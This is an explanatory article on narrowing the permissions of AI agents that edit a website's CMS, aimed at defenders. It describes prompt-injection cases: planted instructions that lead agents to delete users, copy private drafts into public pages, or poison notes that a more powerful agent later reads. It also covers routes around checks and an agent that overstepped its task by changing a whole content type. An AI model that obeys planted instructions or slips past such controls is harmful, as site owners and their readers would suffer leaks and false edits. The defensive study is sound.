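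She wouldn't notice that growth on an ordinary day. An agent whose grant is too narrow hits an error within minutes, and somebody complains. If the grant is too wide, the job still gets finished, so nobody finds out about the extra access until there is an attack or a bad mistake. People who correct grants only when something goes wrong will therefore tend to widen them.

Wrongful denials also vary in how much work they prevent. If software left `edit_others_posts` out of the grant, the agent could still repair the articles that the administrator wrote herself. Noyan's measure would count this as one denied task, the same as if the agent couldn't start at all. His 21% is therefore the share of tasks missing at least one needed permission, and the share of work lost could be smaller.

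A task may not have a single smallest grant of permissions. An agent could find the broken links by reading the articles or by reading a link-checking plugin's report. Each option grants access that the other doesn't, so somebody has to decide which access matters less. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a research system that uses a cost model to select permissions that cover the agent's plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

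### When a person should approve

Only the administrator can answer some questions. If a charity's page has moved to a new domain, software can check that the new page loads, but the administrator may know that the charity split in two and that the page belongs to the wrong half. Human approval also helps when an agent is wrongly denied a right it needs. Bouras and colleagues switched off human approval in their tests, and two repairs failed for lack of a right that a developer could have approved in ordinary use.

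Human review had its best result in Progent, where it reduced successful attacks to zero. Reviewers had little to do, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. But someone reviewing policies for a security experiment is probably more alert than an administrator at the end of the workday.

The evidence that people approve requests out of habit is suggestive but rather thin. The main figure is the 93% approval rate that one vendor reported for its coding agent. Silverlock adds the example of User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading. "An approval that is always granted is not a control," he writes. Neither example shows how often people approve requests they should refuse, and Parkinson and colleagues list the approval of malicious requests among the things that still need to be measured.

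Silverlock would prompt a person only when somebody creates or changes a template, or when the agent is about to do something risky that the grant already covers. Approval of a risky action applies to one fixed action. Everything else inside the grant goes ahead without a prompt, and the system refuses everything outside it.

The administrator would thus approve the link-fixing template once. The grant holds the 12 links to new domains for her to review because they are risky. The CMS could list them together, showing the old address, the new one and the surrounding sentence, so that she can decide on them in one sitting instead of closing 12 pop-ups. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building such questions from facts that the system has stored rather than from the agent's own explanation, which a planted instruction could shape.

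If the agent asks for article 141, Silverlock would have the user start a new task. That is a nuisance for one article, but the agent may be asking because of something it read, and the new task wouldn't have that text in its context.

### Learning from the records

People can improve a template by comparing it with what agents did, a process Silverlock calls the Grant Review Loop. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If the CMS repeatedly refuses an action, causing the work to fail, the system proposes adding the permission, provided that the task's definition includes the action and the data's owner supports the request. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and changes apply only to future runs.

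Here is what this might look like after ten monthly runs of the link-fixing job:

| What the log contains | Possible explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No run needed more than 65 of its 100 replacements | The limit is too high | Propose a lower limit |
| Eight runs left links to the same publisher broken, and the administrator repaired them by hand | The publisher has moved to a new domain | Propose allowing that domain |
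| One run tried to delete a user 300 times | A planted instruction or a confused agent | Investigate, and leave the template alone |
| No run used the tool that restores an earlier version | Nothing has gone wrong yet | Ask what the tool is for before removing it |

Repeated refusals alone are poor evidence that a grant is too narrow, because an attacker can make an agent repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. In CapScope's logs, the agents attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and more than once in 27 of those. If the system had widened a grant automatically after a few refusals, it would have allowed the attacker's action. The administrator's repairs by hand are better evidence, since they happened outside the agent and an instruction planted in a web page couldn't have produced them.

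Parkinson and colleagues suggest counting the extra access agents successfully borrowed rather than the requests the system refused. If an agent borrowed the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the owner gets a proposal to add it to the baseline. They caution that frequent use proves the agent needs the permission but not that it can safely hold it all the time. Small, individually reasonable additions can also add up to a wide grant, so an administrator reviewing a proposal should compare it with the first version of the template as well as the latest one.

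## What can a narrow grant not prevent?

Suppose the agent has fixed the links and the administrator now asks it to update old facts in the same 40 articles. The new grant has to let the agent write its own sentences, because nobody can list the correct ones in advance. The CMS can still check which article the agent is changing, how long the new text is and whether the deadline has passed, but not whether the text is true. If the agent falsely writes that a local restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, the edit can pass the same checks as a correct one.

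A narrower grant reduces this kind of harm but does not eliminate it. Even an agent that can only replace link addresses may choose the wrong page on the right domain.

### Undoing a bad edit

The obvious remedy for a false sentence is to take it out again, and WordPress normally keeps earlier versions of an article. But permission to make a change doesn't mean that anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

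- a complete record of the earlier state exists
- whoever made the change can put that state back without another person's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

An edit to a live article usually fails the last condition, because visitors read it. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five levels of reversibility and put deliberately delivering content to outsiders at the least reversible, even if the sender can delete it later. The administrator could publish a correction about the restaurant, but that only compensates for the mistake. If the agent writes drafts instead, she can discard a bad one before any visitor sees it, but she has to read 40 drafts.

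Restoring an old version can also destroy good work. Suppose the agent edits article 112 at 14:05, an editor rewrites the introduction at 15:00, and at 16:00 the administrator restores the version from before the agent's edit. The editor's new introduction disappears too. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file, including cases where somebody else had changed the file since:

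| Method | Somebody has since changed another paragraph | Somebody has since changed the same passage |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier version | Removes both changes | Removes both changes |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Leaves both changes in place | Leaves both changes in place |
| Merge the versions | Removes the agent's change and keeps the other | Makes no automatic choice |

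Merging works best, but the CMS needs software for it and a person to settle the conflicts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the control that requires the most from the system an agent runs on. The system has to save checkpoints and supply a compensating action for each kind of change that has already taken effect. For example, if a plugin posts every updated article to social media, restoring the article would not remove the post.

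### Limiting the number of edits

Limiting how fast an agent can edit gives people time to notice a problem. If the agent could make only one edit a minute, an editor who noticed after ten minutes would have about ten articles to repair instead of 40. The full 40-article job would then take 40 minutes, which is acceptable for routine edits but too slow for correcting a dangerous error across the site.

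*Agent Abilities for MCP* has a limit of this kind, which is off until an administrator sets it. It counts all of an agent's calls per minute, so a limit tight enough to slow the edits would also slow the agent's reading. A grant that counts only changes would avoid this. Neither limit helps with the restaurant, since one false sentence in one article can do the damage.

### When the agent misreads the request

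In Drupal's example of the secret article, an agent with no tool for publishing a single item changed the publishing setting for the item's whole content type. That change may not even have published the item the user wanted, because it affects new content.

A grant that named only this item would have prevented the mistake. But the CMS would have to base the grant on the request rather than the agent's plan, since the plan needed permission to edit content types. Zhou and Zhang warn that a system can grant exactly what a plan requires and still grant too much, if another plan would do the job with less authority. They propose looking first for an adequate plan within the existing grant and asking for more authority only if there is none. Drupal's agent had no such plan, so it should have told the user that it couldn't publish the item. Under this approach, agents give up more often until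 somebody builds the missing tool.

Drupal recommends writing clearer instructions, with at least four sentences about each tool and a couple about what the agent can and can't do. This should make such mistakes rarer, but it can't rule them out, and Drupal warns against relying on instructions for security.

Some misreadings are also possible under a perfectly narrow grant. Suppose one of the 40 articles quotes figures from a charity's 2019 report, and the link to the report is broken. The agent replaces it with a working link to the 2026 report on the same domain. The replacement meets every condition of the grant, but readers who follow the link won't find the figures.

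A second check that compares the agent's calls with the request can catch some errors. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model turn each request into a plan before the agent read anything. The plan listed the tools the task needed, any argument values that followed from the request, and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then compared each of the agent's calls with the plan.

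Shavit applied this to recorded runs of an agent on GPT-4o, some of which contained planted instructions. The full check cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks. A looser version ignored the order of calls and let the agent freely read the user's own data. It allowed 4.3% of attacks and flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks, or 21.1% after a second model reviewed the flagged calls. For these figures, Shavit assumed that an agent stops when the check blocks it and doesn't look for another route. In a small live trial with a newer agent, no attack succeeded even without the check, so the benefit for current models is unclear.

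A check like this would probably have stopped the change to Drupal's content type, which doesn't belong in a plan to publish one item. It wouldn't have caught the link to the wrong report, because Shavit's plans leave open any value that the agent has to look up, including the new address. The best remedy for that mistake is still for the administrator to review the proposed links herself, which takes her time and works only if she reads them.

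### Private drafts and public pages

Some combinations of permissions let an agent disclose private text. An agent might need to read unpublished articles to keep names and dates consistent, and edit published ones to correct mistakes. With both permissions, it can copy a sentence about next month's redundancies from a draft into a public page. The CMS allows both steps because it checks the agent's permissions but not the source of the text it adds. An attacker could plant an instruction to do this, but an agent trying to be thorough could also do it without being told to.

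*ChainCaps*, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), handles this by recording where each piece of information may go. If the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both of them could:

allowed destinations = destinations of the draft ∩ destinations of the public article

If text from the draft may go only to other drafts and text from the public article may go anywhere, a paragraph based on both may go only to other drafts. The software can't detect which words influenced the model, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on what the model writes next.

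Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 of which were attacks. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. These results depended on good descriptions of what each tool reads and where it sends information. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let the agent finish only half the harmless tasks. On a website with dozens of plugins, somebody would need to write such descriptions and keep them up to date.

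Silverlock's Trust Ratchet is a blunter method that doesn't follow individual pieces of text. The people who run the system decide in advance which data is protected and which outward channels the agent should lose after reading it. On a CMS, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks to read an unpublished article.
2. The CMS fetches the article but doesn't yet show it to the agent.
3. The CMS removes the agent's access to every tool that can change a public page or contact another site. It also cancels or finishes any such work already in progress.
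4. Every component that enforces the limits confirms the change, and the CMS then releases the article. If a confirmation is missing, the agent gets nothing.

Even the tool that tests links has to go, because an agent can put private information in the address it requests. The agent can't regain these tools during the task, and no person can restore them for it. Here is the effect on four steps of one job:

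| Step | Checks on single calls | With the Trust Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a date in public article 112 | Allow | Allow |
| Read an unpublished article | Allow | Allow, after removing the outward tools |
| Copy a private sentence into public article 113 | Allow | Refuse |
| Correct a date in public article 114 | Allow | Refuse, although the edit is harmless |

The administrator can avoid the last refusal by having the agent finish its public edits before it opens any drafts. But the agent can't write a public teaser for an unpublished article in one task, because it has to read the private text first. The administrator would have to start a new task, and the same restrictions would apply to the article there unless somebody with the authority had cleared it for that use.

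Silverlock's design allows very limited outputs. In his example, a finance agent that has read protected accounts can still post a status and some totals to one fixed channel, but no free text. A CMS could similarly let an agent set an article's "coming soon" date after reading the draft. He acknowledges that a broad policy will block harmless work, and that information can still leak through a compromised destination, an output format that allows too much, or a route outside the controls. He reports no test results, so nobody knows how much ordinary editorial work the design would block.

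### Disclosure without copying

An agent can also reveal private information without copying any of it. Suppose it reads the draft about redundancies and then has to choose an old article for the home page. It picks a guide to employment law, which is public and which it is allowed to feature. If it would have picked a recipe had it not read the draft, its choice gives readers a hint about the redundancies.

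In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that a monitor examining one run at a time can't detect the draft's influence on the agent's choice without false alarms. An agent that had never seen the draft could also have chosen the employment guide, so flagging that choice would sometimes be a false alarm. Detecting the influence requires comparing two runs that differ only in the private information.

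In one example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. A busy hour is an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential interview in the other. The assistant offers a different free hour in each run, so its choice can reveal why she is busy. When nine language models judged the steps one at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials and the ninth objected in three. When the same models saw both runs together, eight identified the problem every time and the other did so in 17 of the 30 trials.

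Comparing runs means doing the work at least twice. Blocking all public output after the agent reads a draft also stops the leak, but it blocks innocent choices too. For a website, the simplest solution is to have an agent without access to drafts choose the home page article. That agent might feature something that clashes with next week's news, which an agent that had read the drafts could have avoided.

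### Text that another agent reads later

A limited agent can save text that causes harm only when a more powerful agent reads it. Suppose one agent may read comments and write internal notes, and it copies a comment containing a planted instruction into its notes. Its grant expires that evening, but the next morning the administrator's maintenance agent, which may change the site's settings, reads the notes and follows the instruction. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The notes might also mislead a human administrator, for example if the first agent recorded a commenter's made-up claim as fact.

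Silverlock would check what a task starts with, including saved memory and material from other tasks. If nobody had classified that material, the task would start with restricted permissions or not start at all. This is difficult on a website, where most of the text comes from somebody other than the agent's user. Most tasks would start restricted until people had classified the site's content.

Another approach, suggested by Zhou and Zhang, is to link each claim in an agent's summary to its source and record which decisions that source may influence. A comment could then supply a fact about what readers think, but never permission to change a setting. They consider it an open problem to keep these links intact when an agent combines and rewrites several sources. In the meantime, the safest course is to keep agents with powerful permissions away from stored content, even though a person then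 has to pass on any information the agents need.

Cleaning up afterwards is also hard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can trace which decisions relied on a record that later proved bad. A CMS could help by logging which stored items an agent read before each change. After finding the planted instruction in the notes, the administrator could then look up every edit by an agent that had read them. The log would be longer and reveal more about what people work on, and she would still have to judge which of those edits the notes had influenced.

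### Routes around the check

Designs in research papers often assume that an agent can't get around their controls. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce agents' tool permissions, assumes that an agent can't call a tool it hasn't been granted. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) likewise excludes attackers who can bypass its checks. A website's owner has to make sure these assumptions hold.

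Application passwords are a common gap in a narrow grant because they also work outside the MCP server. The best remedy is to attach the grant to the password, so that the CMS applies it on every route that accepts the password. This works only if every plugin with its own route checks permissions properly. A token that works only on the MCP server is simpler and limits where the agent can act, but the agent still uses the user's permissions there.

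A narrow grant does not limit a browser agent that works in the administrator's logged-in session. The agent uses the same pages and buttons as she does, so the CMS receives no agent credential that it could use to look up a grant. South writes that such an agent's actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's, and that these agents bypass controls built for programs.

One partial answer is Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that lets an agent sign its web requests. A website can then recognise which company's agent is visiting. But the signature doesn't establish what the agent may do on the site, and an agent that doesn't sign its requests still looks like a person.

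The administrator can instead give the browser agent its own account and keep it out of her session. If the CMS attaches the grant to that account, it can limit which articles the agent edits. The CMS can't easily limit the agent to changing link addresses, because the agent uses the ordinary editing page, which submits the whole article, rather than the narrow link-replacing tool. She also has another account to maintain. An organisation that runs the agent on its own machines can block all network connections except the approved route, as Silverlock recommends, but a website's owner can't do this for a commercial assistant on another company's servers.

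### What the checks guarantee and what depends on the agent

If the grant is correct and the checks cover every route, the CMS can guarantee some things about the link-fixing agent regardless of which model it uses. Other things depend on how well the model behaves:

| The CMS can guarantee that the agent | The CMS can't guarantee that the agent |
|---|---|
| Changes only articles 101 to 140 | Chooses the page that the author meant |
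| Makes no more than 100 replacements | Leaves a link alone when it is unsure |
| Makes no changes after 17:00 | Reports accurately what it did before then |
| Has no tool for deleting accounts | Ignores instructions planted in a page |

Pandey and colleagues found examples of both kinds of safety. In one experiment, an agent could share calendar details in small steps that were each allowed but together could exceed what the user had agreed to. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, while one using Gemma-4 never did. When the researchers added a check on the running total, neither agent exceeded the limit, and the check blocked none of the harmless runs.

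They also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would let private reasons influence the meeting times it offered, and found no leak in 80 runs. That result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3.7%, and it applies only to that model in that test. If the administrator's AI provider replaces the model behind her agent, the limits in her grant stay the same, but she needs new evidence about how the agent behaves within them.
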